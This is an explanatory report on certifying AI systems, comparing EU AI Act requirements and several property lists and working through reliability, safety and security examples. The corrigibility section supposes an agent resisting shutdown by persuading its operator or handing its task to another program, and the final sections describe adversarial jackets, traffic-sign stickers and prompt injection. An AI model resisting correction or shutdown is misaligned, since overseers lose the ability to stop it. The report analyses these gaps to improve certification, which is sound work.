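# Which properties should an AI system have to be certified? Fairness, transparency, autonomy, data protection, safety, corrigibility, security and reliability, and the difficulty of agreeing on them

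## What it means to certify an AI system

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods for fire safety, and many factories hold certificates for how they manage quality. Governments and professional bodies have proposed certifying AI systems too, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

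Demand for certification comes from people who have to rely on a system they cannot inspect. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of quality that outsiders struggle to see. "Credence attributes" show up only as trends over many observations. A rejected loan applicant cannot tell from one decision whether the lender's software is biased, but someone who collects thousands of decisions may be able to. "Potemkin attributes", such as whether the developer tested the system rigorously before release, cannot be seen from outside however long anyone watches. A certifier can collect the loan decisions, ask for inside access to check the testing, and publish results that everyone else can use.

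### Who writes, who tests and who relies on the result

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. A legislature, a standards organisation, or the owner of a private scheme, such as a trade association, may set those requirements. An assessor examines the object and a certifier issues the certificate, though often one body does both. The audience is the people who read the certificate and act on it. In an example from Cihon and colleagues, a corporation builds an AI system, a consulting firm assesses it, a government agency certifies it, and consumers use the certificate to decide whether to buy.

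An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities, so accreditation for testing toys is no evidence of skill with AI. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026, the Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which replaced two older international associations, has run the arrangement under which members accept each other's accredited results across borders. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021), published by IAF, one of those older associations.

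Assessments also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as a first party, so an audit that a company calls "external" may be a first-party assessment. A second party, such as a purchaser, has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. ISO/IEC call the provider's own statement a "declaration" and reserve the word "certification" for third parties. Many writers on AI ignore this distinction and speak of "self-certification", which this report calls "self-assessment".

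Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven programmes and proposals, comparing self-assessment with third-party schemes. They rated self-assessment easier to run but worse at ensuring that labels are accurate, because the firm that wants the label also decides whether it has earned it. Later penalties can make labels more accurate, but they come too late where the first failure could be catastrophic. The ratings are the reviewers' judgements, based on public documents, three interviews and research on certification in other industries, so they indicate where problems are likely but not how large they are.

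Certifiers repeat their checks, a process called surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. A valid certificate provides assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### Certifying a product, a process or an organisation

In 2020, Malta's government launched a product certification scheme in which each certificate covers one AI system for one use. Applicants have to describe how the system handles failures. Most must also add two pieces of software, a "harness" that controls what happens in specified failure modes and a "forensic node" that logs activity and is physically located in Malta. By May 2021, nobody had applied.

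Process certification covers how a developer collects data, tests a model and decides to release it. In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a "Turing Certification" under which outside auditors would examine a company, its development processes and the finished system. Australia had not adopted it when Cihon and colleagues wrote, and they found no AI scheme devoted to process management alone.

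An example of certifying an organisation comes from Denmark, where three business associations and the national consumer council were developing a label for companies that covers IT security, data management and procedures for dealing with algorithmic bias. Standards for how an organisation runs its work are called management system standards. The best known is ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a counterpart for AI.

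A buyer who confuses these objects can make a serious mistake. A company may follow every procedure in its manual and still release a system that works poorly for older users. A system may also do well on every test even though its maker kept no usable records and could not repeat the result with the next version. Certificates of different kinds can support each other, but an organisation's certificate contains no measurement of any particular system.

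### What a property needs before anyone can certify it

A property, in this context, is a quality that an AI system is required to have, such as fairness or reliability. Before an assessor can check one, somebody has to supply four things:

- a definition, which settles what the word means;
- a measurement, meaning a procedure that produces a result;
- a threshold, the value the result must reach;
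- a stated scope of use, the conditions under which the result is supposed to hold.

Operationalising a property means filling in these items so that different assessors reach the same result. The checkable conditions this produces are called criteria.

A bicycle helmet illustrates all four. "Safe" is too vague to test, so US regulators broke it into several narrower requirements, among them that the helmet softens a blow, stays on the head and leaves the rider's side vision clear. *Bicycle Helmets*, a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, explains how to test the first of these. A tester puts an instrument that records peak acceleration inside a dummy head, straps on the helmet, attaches the head to a rail or guide wire and drops it onto an anvil that stands in for pavement or a kerb. The threshold is 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity, and the helmet fails if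 any sample exceeds it. For the other two requirements, straps may stretch by at most 30 millimetres, and the rider must be able to see at least 105 degrees to either side.

Defining the scope of a certification takes more work than one might expect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists the permitted impact sites, anvil types, orders of impact and conditioning environments for testing bicycle helmets, and a helmet fails if a tester can make it fail under any combination of them. The Commission therefore looks for the worst case. A pass is not evidence that the helmet protects its wearer outside those conditions, for example in a motorcycle crash.

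Two features of the example carry over to AI. First, people chose the threshold of 300, and more accurate measurement could not have settled that choice. Second, the dummy head has no brain, so the criterion is only a stand-in for what riders care about, and a helmet could meet it and still protect badly in a crash that nobody thought to simulate. Cihon and colleagues use the term "means-ends decoupling" for cases where applicants meet the criteria but the purpose behind the criteria still suffers. They distinguish it from "symbol-substance decoupling", in which the object never met the criteria.

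Certification can proceed on less than this. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows requirements to be general and lets inspectors use their professional judgement to decide whether they are met. As a result, two honest inspectors may disagree, and the reader of a certificate will not know which of them did the inspection.

### What machine learning makes difficult

A helmet maker can test another helmet of the same model and expect a similar reading. That expectation is weaker for machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain why in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, and most of the reasons they give are problems with the measurement.

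Learned behaviour is hard to verify by reading a system's design. For many systems, engineers cannot explain the inner workings in a way that other engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from testing. But performance can drop sharply when the cases met in use differ even slightly from the test cases, and the provider may have bought or downloaded training data whose origins are poorly documented. The same model can also give different answers to the same input on different runs. Testers can suppress this variation by fixing the random seed and the hardware and software versions, but customers use the system on shared, constantly changing servers and may never see those conditions.

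Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require the measured property to stay stable when a test is repeated, rather than require identical outputs. The laboratory would fix seeds and versions for a baseline, vary conditions in a controlled way, and report the spread and a confidence interval along with the score. This is workable, but it makes the pass mark harder to apply. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent accuracy and a system gets 955 of 1,000 randomly drawn test cases right. The standard error is the square root of 0.955 × 0.045 / 1,000, or about 0.66 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly 94.2 to 96.8. The true accuracy may therefore be below the threshold even though the score is above it. Someone has to decide in advance whether the certificate requires the score or the true accuracy to meet the threshold.

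Thresholds would be a separate problem even if measurement were perfect. A miss rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in software that supports medical diagnosis. A horizontal standard, which covers AI in general, can therefore prescribe methods and records but cannot set thresholds that suit every use. Bisconti and Galisai would leave those to sector profiles, documents that add measurements and thresholds for one field.

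Scope is the item most likely to go out of date, because providers update models and the world around them changes. An AI system is also usually one component among operators, procedures and other software. For example, a tool that predicts equipment failure does little harm by itself. The risk depends on how maintenance crews read its warnings and whether false alarms lead them to ignore it, which testing the tool alone doesn't show. The remaining item, definition, is more a human problem than a machine learning one, because people mean different things by a word like "bias" in different settings.

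### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to put such requirements into law. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics and recruitment. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws or a safety component of one. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements, which the European Commission's *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* summarises in plain terms.

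| Article | Subject | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Adequate assessment and reduction of risks |
| 10 | Data governance | High-quality datasets, to limit discriminatory outcomes |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Enough detail for authorities to judge compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Logs that make results traceable |
| 13 | Transparency | Clear information for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system |
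| 14 | Human oversight | Arrangements that let people understand, interrupt and override the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each |

The list mixes qualities of the system with duties of its maker. The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closest to the helmet standard, but it sets no general pass mark. It requires providers to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness (the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions differ from those expected) and cybersecurity, and to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring an appropriate level, but the provider picks the measurement and reports the score.

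Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee drafts it with experts from industry, academia and civil society. National standards bodies vote on the draft. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, including accuracy, robustness, human oversight and the quality of datasets.

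Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity. A system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the law's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Providers may instead defend their own methods, at greater expense. For now they have little choice, because only the standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025), and the rest were still in development. If Bisconti and Galisai are right about horizontal standards, the finished set may still leave many thresholds open.

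The standards also affect who assesses a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems without an outside body, so the result is a declaration and not a certificate in the vocabulary above. Providers of biometric systems may do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated for the task. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which may require a third party.

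These rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, because standards and national authorities were delayed. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law by the 2028 date. A provider that lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without new certification until it significantly changes the design.

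If an AI system is substantially modified after its assessment, the provider must repeat the assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

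## The lists that have been proposed and how they were drawn up

The AI Act's requirements are one list of properties among many. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, published seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Later that year, in *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Cremers, Englander and colleagues proposed six audit areas as the basis for a German certification scheme. Their team came from computer science, philosophy and law, and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS led the project. In November 2020 Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel set out ten criteria in *Certification of AI systems*, a paper for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's national platform for AI.

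Two lists come from standards organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The standard ISO/IEC 25059, also published in 2023, adapts an established model of software quality to AI. A second edition will replace it, according to ISO/IEC's *Software engineering*. Members voted on the draft until March 2026, and CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), which reproduces part of the draft, gives July 2027 as the publication date.

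The engineers' association IEEE runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. Corrêa and Mönig (2024) wrote *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* for the regional initiative in North Rhine-Westphalia that had also produced the Fraunhofer audit areas. The most recent list, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as calling other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* reproduces the January 2026 version.

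| List | Main entries | Starting point | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Human oversight and freedom to decide; safety and robustness; privacy and sound handling of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; accountability | Fundamental rights and ethical principles | Seven requirements of equal importance |
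| Fraunhofer audit areas (2019) | Autonomy and control; fairness; transparency; reliability; security; data protection | Law and ethics, with input from computer science | Six parallel areas |
| Plattform Lernende Systeme (2020) | *Minimum:* transparency and accountability; safety and reliability; no unintended side effects; equality and non-discrimination; privacy; self-determination. *Additional:* open interfaces; human-centredness and usability; sustainability; marking and limiting the system's functions | Hazards and legally protected interests | Minimum and additional criteria |
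| NIST framework (2023) | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | Risk management | One base, one cross-cutting characteristic, five others |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023; draft second edition 2025) | Functional suitability; performance efficiency; compatibility; interaction capability; reliability; security; maintainability; flexibility; safety | Software quality | A tree of characteristics and sub-characteristics |
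| IEEE CertifAIEd | Transparency; accountability; algorithmic bias; privacy | Ethical principles | Four sets of criteria |
| Catalog of General Ethical Requirements (2024) | Fairness; privacy and data protection; safety and robustness; sustainability; transparency and explainability; truthfulness | Ethical principles, fitted to EU law | Four overarching principles above six specific ones |
| AIUC-1 (2026 version) | Data and privacy; security; safety; reliability; accountability; society | Hazards | Six domains with 49 requirements |

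Not all of these lists lead to a certificate. The EU expert group wrote guidelines, and NIST's framework has no direct certification path, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Such lists matter because people who design certification schemes borrow from them. Cremers and colleagues, for example, started from the EU group's recommendations.

The lists also differ in which properties they make main entries. Fairness, or bias, is a main entry in six of the eight. The ISO/IEC draft gives it no entry of its own in the product quality model. In AIUC-1, "biased outputs" are one item in a requirement on harmful outputs, alongside angry responses and offensive content. CertifAIEd has no main entry for safety or reliability, so its certificate is not evidence that a system works well.

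### Four ways of deriving a list

A list derived from law starts with a right or duty and works out what it requires of the system. Cremers and colleagues derive fairness from the principle of equal treatment, which forbids treating like cases differently, or different cases alike, without an objective reason. They conclude that facial recognition must generally not make more errors with people of a certain skin colour, and that voice control must cope with particular accents. They base data protection on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Germany's data protection act.

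Such requirements carry authority because the provider must obey the law with or without a certificate. But the law may require something engineers cannot deliver. Cremers and colleagues give the example of unlimited transparency, and say lawyers must then ask whether anyone may use the application at all.

Statutes also change. Corrêa and Mönig built their data protection requirements on the GDPR, including its ban, with certain exceptions, on processing sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Two years later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), EU legislators extended the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias beyond providers of high-risk systems, though the data must still be strictly necessary for that purpose. A certifier who relied only on the 2024 catalogue might reject a bias test that is now lawful.

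Lists derived from **ethical principles** start with values that may not be required by law. The EU expert group derived four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from fundamental rights and turned the principles into seven requirements. Corrêa and Mönig's list has three levels. The top level contains autonomy, beneficence, "no harm" and accountability. The second contains six overall requirements, such as human oversight and the inclusion of affected people, and the third contains six specific principles, each with practices and software tools.

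Getting from one level to the next is difficult. Cremers and colleagues objected that the EU group's recommendations were too general for certification because they did not account for the details of national law or turn ethical requirements into anything an inspector could apply. Corrêa and Mönig get much more specific, for example by comparing how often a credit scoring system gives good scores to different ethnic groups. But their four top principles do not lead to exactly these six specific ones. They chose the six by consulting experts, surveying the literature and looking at recent AI research, so another team could start from the same principles and end up with a different list.

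A third approach takes an existing model of software quality and adds whatever AI seems to need. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) recounts that Microsoft based its idea of trustworthy computing in the early 2000s on security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. After two decades of research, the usual set had become reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI, Wing adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical data collection and use, and ends the list with "others, yet to be identified". She says the properties overlap and does not try to derive them from anything more basic.

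The ISO/IEC committee worked in a similar way. It kept the general model for software and added sub-characteristics for AI, which in the second-edition draft are functional adaptability, user controllability, transparency, robustness, intervenability and environmental sustainability. It also changed the note on functional correctness, because machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances. The resulting list includes entries, such as installability, that someone arguing from ethics would be unlikely to propose. Ethical concerns get much less room. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), a draft of the first edition, puts accountability, fairness, privacy, human control of technology and several other themes under a single sub-characteristic called "societal and ethical risk mitigation". An assessor who wants to measure fairness will need another source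 for the method.

Finally, a list can start from **hazards**. AIUC-1 begins each domain by describing a hazard, then lists requirements meant to prevent it or limit the damage. The security hazards, for example, include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system reads. Zeltser reports that the requirements map to entries in MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, two public catalogues of threats to AI systems.

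This approach covers dangers that the others tend to leave implicit. Two AIUC-1 requirements address the misuse of a system for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No other list in the table has a main entry for misuse, although Cremers and colleagues recommend covering it in a risk analysis.

Hazard analysis still requires someone to decide whose losses count. Five of AIUC-1's six domain descriptions mention harm to the organisation that supplies or uses the system, such as fines, liability or reputational damage. That is understandable for a list written by an insurer, but harms to outsiders that never lead to a claim may get less attention.

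Zeltser also questions AIUC's independence, because it writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their own business would bear the losses if certified agents failed. This gives AIUC a reason to test carefully for failures that its insurance covers, but not necessarily for others. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what to submit.

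Organisations have begun to use the scheme anyway. BSI, the British standards body, offers part of the audit (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October 2026 the AICPA, which represents US accountants, joined with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). In November the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had earned an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

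Many lists mix these approaches. The Fraunhofer team combined law with ethics and then adjusted the result to suit computer scientists. Heesen and colleagues aimed their minimum criteria mainly at "evident and immediate hazards", but several of those criteria, such as privacy and non-discrimination, are also legal rights.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) derived eight dimensions from interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. Five describe the system: the scope of the agent's authority, assurance mechanisms, data trustworthiness, architectural containment, and traceability and comprehensibility. The other three describe the organisation: governance, human oversight and the sustainability of workforce skills.

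Fairness is missing from the eight dimensions, even though Bosch and colleagues include it among the standard properties in the literature. This may be because the interviewees were mostly architects and technical leads introducing generative AI in software engineering, and the study did not set out to interview people affected by automated decisions. The omission would be a flaw in a certification scheme that copied the list, but it is not a flaw in the study, because Bosch and colleagues meant the dimensions for diagnosing organisations.

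### How the starting point decides what gets in

**Sustainability** is a full principle for Corrêa and Mönig, who began with the duty to avoid harm to individuals, communities and the environment. They set thresholds for emissions of carbon dioxide and equivalent gases. A system counts as minimal risk if its development emits up to 50 kilograms, limited risk up to 250 kilograms and high risk up to 50 tonnes. The risk is unacceptable if the system emits more than 50 tonnes in a single month of training or use.

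These numbers leave a gap. A developer who emitted 40 tonnes a month for three months would produce 120 tonnes, which is above the range for high risk, but would never exceed the monthly figure for unacceptable risk, so the system would fit no category. Corrêa and Mönig also set a limit on emissions per use, 50 grams for minimal risk, which they align with EU limits for cars per kilometre. They do not explain why one output of a model should correspond to a kilometre of driving.

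Other lists give environmental sustainability less prominence or leave it out. The EU group's list combines it with social well-being in one requirement. Heesen and colleagues make it an additional criterion, though their minimum criteria cover unintended effects on the environment. The ISO/IEC draft places it under performance efficiency, beside response time and use of resources, and includes environmental risk mitigation in a separate model of quality in use. AIUC-1 has no requirement on the subject.

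The starting point of a list does not by itself determine which properties end up on it. Cremers and colleagues, for example, name environmental protection among the social interests that certification should serve, but none of their six audit areas covers it. The University of Bonn took part in both the 2019 white paper and the 2024 catalogue, but only the catalogue includes sustainability.

Few guidelines mention **truthfulness**. Corrêa and Mönig suggest this is probably because systems that produce fluent text and realistic images were not yet common when the lists of 2019 and 2020 appeared. They made truthfulness one of their six specific principles, with requirements on labelling AI-generated content, grounding answers in reliable sources and checking facts.

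Corrêa and Mönig say an AI falsehood occurs only when a generative model has access to the truth, in its training data or another source, and still produces content that departs from it. If a developer trained a model only on flat-earth literature and it said the Earth is flat, they would call this incompetence and treat it as a matter of safety or reliability.

AIUC-1 does not use this distinction. It places "hallucinated or factually incorrect outputs" under reliability and deceptive content under safety, and it requires outside testers to check for hallucinations at least every three months. The flat-earth model's false answers would count as a reliability problem whatever its training data contained. This approach is more useful to a customer who loses money because of a wrong answer, since it does not depend on finding out what the model had access to. A developer deciding whether to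 replace the data or change how the model uses them would get more use from the catalogue's distinction.

**Accountability** raises a different difficulty because it concerns people and organisations at least as much as software. The EU group makes it a separate requirement, and Corrêa and Mönig make it one of their four overarching principles. They say it should be possible to trace responsibility to human beings when someone violates the other three. Accountability is the largest domain in AIUC-1, with 15 of the 49 requirements. Those 15 include naming a person responsible for each significant change, planning for failures, checking suppliers and keeping logs.

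The ISO/IEC draft puts accountability under security, next to authenticity and non-repudiation (someone who has taken an action cannot later deny it). In this sense, a system is accountable if its records show who did what. A hospital could have perfect records of which program recommended a wrong dose and still have nobody whose job it was to check the recommendation. A product quality model can cover the records but not the lack of a person to check, because that person's job is not part of the product.

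Accountability is not one of Fraunhofer's six areas. Cremers and colleagues discuss responsibility and liability at length as legal questions raised by AI, and they ask for logs and documentation under transparency. Their approach is close to the technical sense of accountability in the ISO/IEC draft, although the team started from law.

### Flat lists, trees and minimum criteria

The structure of a list affects what a certificate means. Fraunhofer's list gives no audit area priority over another. The team drew the boundaries so that, as far as possible, a single specialist could evaluate each area. This makes an audit easier to organise, but the list does not settle what to do when a change improves one area and worsens another. Cremers and colleagues leave such conflicts to the legal principle of proportionality, which an assessor must apply case by case.

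NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. It places "accountable and transparent" alongside them, as a characteristic that relates to all the others. If a bank approved loans by lottery, approval rates would be about equal across ethnic groups, so the system would do well on one common measure of fairness. But it would not help the bank predict who is likely to repay. An assessor using a flat list could record a pass for fairness and a failure for reliability. Under NIST's structure, the system would not be trustworthy, however well it scored on the other characteristics, because it is not reliable.

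Heesen and colleagues separate criteria that every certified system must meet from those that a provider may add for what they call "certification plus". The distinction helps small companies that cannot afford to have everything examined. However, two certificates from the same scheme can cover different things, so a buyer has to check what each one covers. Stefan Wrobel, the director of Fraunhofer IAIS, was an author of both this list and the flat list from the year before.

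ISO/IEC divides each broad characteristic into narrower ones. This lets an assessor be specific, but not every narrower characteristic suits a pass mark. One example is functional adaptability, the degree to which a system can learn from data or from its previous actions and use this in later predictions. More adaptability often improves results, but according to the CEN draft it can also make unhelpful outcomes more likely, because the system builds on its own earlier choices.

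Corrêa and Mönig combine their levels of principle with four levels of risk modelled on the AI Act, and assess the risk separately for each specific principle. Weather forecasting, for instance, is minimal risk for fairness and high risk for safety. Separate assessments are sensible, since a wrong storm forecast can kill people without discriminating against anyone, but they are hard to apply consistently. Under safety, the catalogue lists software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes as an unacceptable risk, and the only requirement is to shut it down. Under fairness, the same kind of software is an example of a high-risk use that needs human moderators.

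### From "control" to corrigibility

Fraunhofer IAIS's announcement of the 2019 project says that certification criteria should include "fairness, transparency, autonomy, control, data protection, safety, security and reliability". The institute's *White paper* has six audit areas rather than eight because it treats autonomy and control as one area, and its security area covers both protection against attacks and protection against dangers that the application itself creates.

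The announcement also makes the transparency requirement much stricter than it is in the white paper. In the announcement, users must be able to fully interpret, trace and reproduce the results. In the white paper, they need only understand an output well enough to give or refuse informed consent, while experts trace how the system works.

Seven of the eight words are common in other lists. The remaining one, "control", stands where corrigibility might have been. Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept or assist correction and shutdown by its legitimate operators. None of the eight lists in the table has an entry by that name. A smaller or newer scheme may use the word, but the best-known lists offer only neighbouring ideas:

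- Fraunhofer's "autonomy and control" requires that users can intervene, withdraw their consent and switch the application off completely.
- The ISO/IEC draft defines user controllability as the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time. Intervenability is the corresponding term for an operator who intervenes to prevent harm.
- Corrêa and Mönig require human oversight and control, with procedures for people to review what a system does and step in.
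- AIUC-1 requires mechanisms for human intervention when outputs are harmful or wrong.

All four concern what people can do to a system, whereas corrigibility concerns how the system responds when they try. An agent with a working stop button might still talk its operator out of pressing it, or hand its task to another program before the button is pressed. An assessor who checked only that the button stops the agent would miss both problems.

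AIUC-1 could catch some of this behaviour indirectly. It requires safeguards that keep an agent's actions consistent with its declared objectives, and outside testers must look for unauthorised tool calls at least every three months. Avoiding a shutdown by starting another program without permission would count as an unauthorised action, but persuading the operator not to shut the agent down might involve no tool call. The requirement on deceptive content could apply if the agent lied, but probably not if it used true statements selectively. AIUC-1 does not require a test in which someone tries to stop or correct an agent and records whether it cooperates.

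The 2019 white paper suggests why its team did not consider the question. Cremers and colleagues wrote that so-called autonomous systems can choose the means to an end, but that people set the end. They also considered the ethics only of specific applications with set tasks, and left whether to build general intelligence outside the scope of certification. On those assumptions, the main threat to control is a user who trusts the system too much or lacks the information to intervene, and an off switch with clear instructions is a reasonable answer.

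## Reliability, safety and security

Most of these lists name reliability, safety and security, though some treat one as part of another. People use the words loosely, and a product that lacks one often lacks the others. An assessor still has to distinguish them, because each needs a different kind of test.

### What the terms mean

Reliability is the probability that something does its required job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, takes this definition from an aerospace standard. A claim of 99.9 per cent reliability is therefore incomplete without the job, period and conditions it applies to. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that the claim needs a definition of failure,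 and argue that the evidence for it holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same.

A system is safe if its risk of causing harm is acceptable, and people have to decide how much risk that is. Aviation standards define risk as the frequency of an event combined with its severity, and the AI Act uses nearly the same definition. A system can be safe without being reliable. A car with a flat battery, for example, is unreliable but seldom hurts anyone.

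Security is the ability to withstand an adversary, meaning someone who tries to make the system misbehave or give up information. Unlike a natural hazard such as rain on a camera, an adversary may study the system to find its weakest point.

Accuracy, the share of correct outputs on a given set of cases, is one of the measurements behind a reliability claim, but it can mislead on its own. If one video frame in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, software that never reports one is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Engineers therefore also measure recall, the share of real pedestrians that the software detects, and precision, the share of its alarms that concern a real pedestrian. Which matters more depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters, and so cares more about recall. How accurate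 a system must be is a separate decision, discussed in a later section.

Robustness means maintaining performance under unexpected inputs or conditions. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the word has no testable meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. For example, a provider might promise that recall will fall by no more than two percentage points in fog, but this promise would not cover precision or performance in snow.

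Robustness contributes to reliability, security and safety. Coping with fog is part of reliability if fog is among the stated conditions, while coping with an input designed to cause an error is part of security. Both kinds of robustness matter for safety if an error could hurt someone.

### One pedestrian detector in three versions

Suppose a city runs driverless shuttles, each with a detector that must report pedestrians in the shuttle's path. The specification covers one year on the city's routes. In that time, the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 and raise at most one false alarm per 100 kilometres.

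One version of the detector never misses anyone in daylight or on dry roads, but misses one pedestrian in 200 on roads that are both dark and wet. Only 1 per cent of encounters happen on such roads, so the overall rate is one miss in 20,000, half the maximum rate in the specification. The detector is still unsafe, because its errors come where the shuttle needs the longest distance to stop and the pedestrian is least likely to see it coming.

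The fault lies in the specification, since a separate limit for dark, wet roads would have caught the problem. Safety engineers look for hazards and then write such requirements to control them. But testing against the old specification would not have shown that a requirement was missing.

Delseny and colleagues describe a set of properties from the US Federal Aviation Administration that separates the two tasks. "Intent" means that the defined functions are correct and complete, given what people want from the system. "Correctness" means that the implementation matches those functions under foreseeable conditions. This detector has correctness but lacks intent, and a reliability test checks only correctness.

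Another version never misses a pedestrian, but it is unreliable because it stops for shadows and plastic bags every two kilometres, fifty times as often as the specification allows. It is probably still safe at 15 kilometres an hour on a closed campus, where a needless stop causes a delay of a few seconds. On a motorway, the same stops could cause rear-end collisions. The detector's safety therefore depends on where and how fast the vehicle drives, and a certificate has to state both.

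In this version, the result also depends heavily on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a generative AI system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the case to a person. This is sensible, because developers would otherwise have a reason to make systems guess. But a manufacturer could stretch the rule by recording every needless stop as justified caution, and the shuttle's failures would disappear from the record. Before testing begins, the certifier should decide which stops count as failures.

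A third version meets the specification in all weathers, including on dark, wet roads. Then somebody prints a jacket with a pattern that makes the detector ignore whoever wears it. The software has not changed, and its measured reliability is still correct if the stated conditions exclude attacks. But the shuttle's safety now depends on how many people wear the jacket and why. A safety claim therefore always rests on an assumption about adversaries, even if it is that there are none. Delseny and colleagues explicitly exclude cybersecurity from their white paper, and a certificate could do the same, provided its readers can find the exclusion.

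### A sticker on a traffic sign

The jacket is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a model make a mistake. An attacker usually finds one with a program that repeatedly adjusts a pattern, keeping the changes that push the model towards a wrong answer. On a traffic sign, the result may look like an ordinary sticker, but it can stop a car's software from detecting the sign or cause it to detect a sign that does not exist.

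Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against one function of a particular system, but the success rate across systems was much lower than the earlier work suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected.

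Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the software's memory of earlier frames. Suppose, for illustration, that a sticker hides a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames, the car films the sign in 30 frames, and the software stores a sign after detecting it once. If the frames were independent, the probability that the sticker would hide the sign in all 30 would be about 21 per cent (0.95³⁰). The same memory would help an attacker who wants to create a false sign. A pattern that fools the model in only 5 per cent of frames would succeed at least once in 30 with a probability of about 79 per cent. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figures would differ, but a test of the model alone could still overstate or understate the car's vulnerability.

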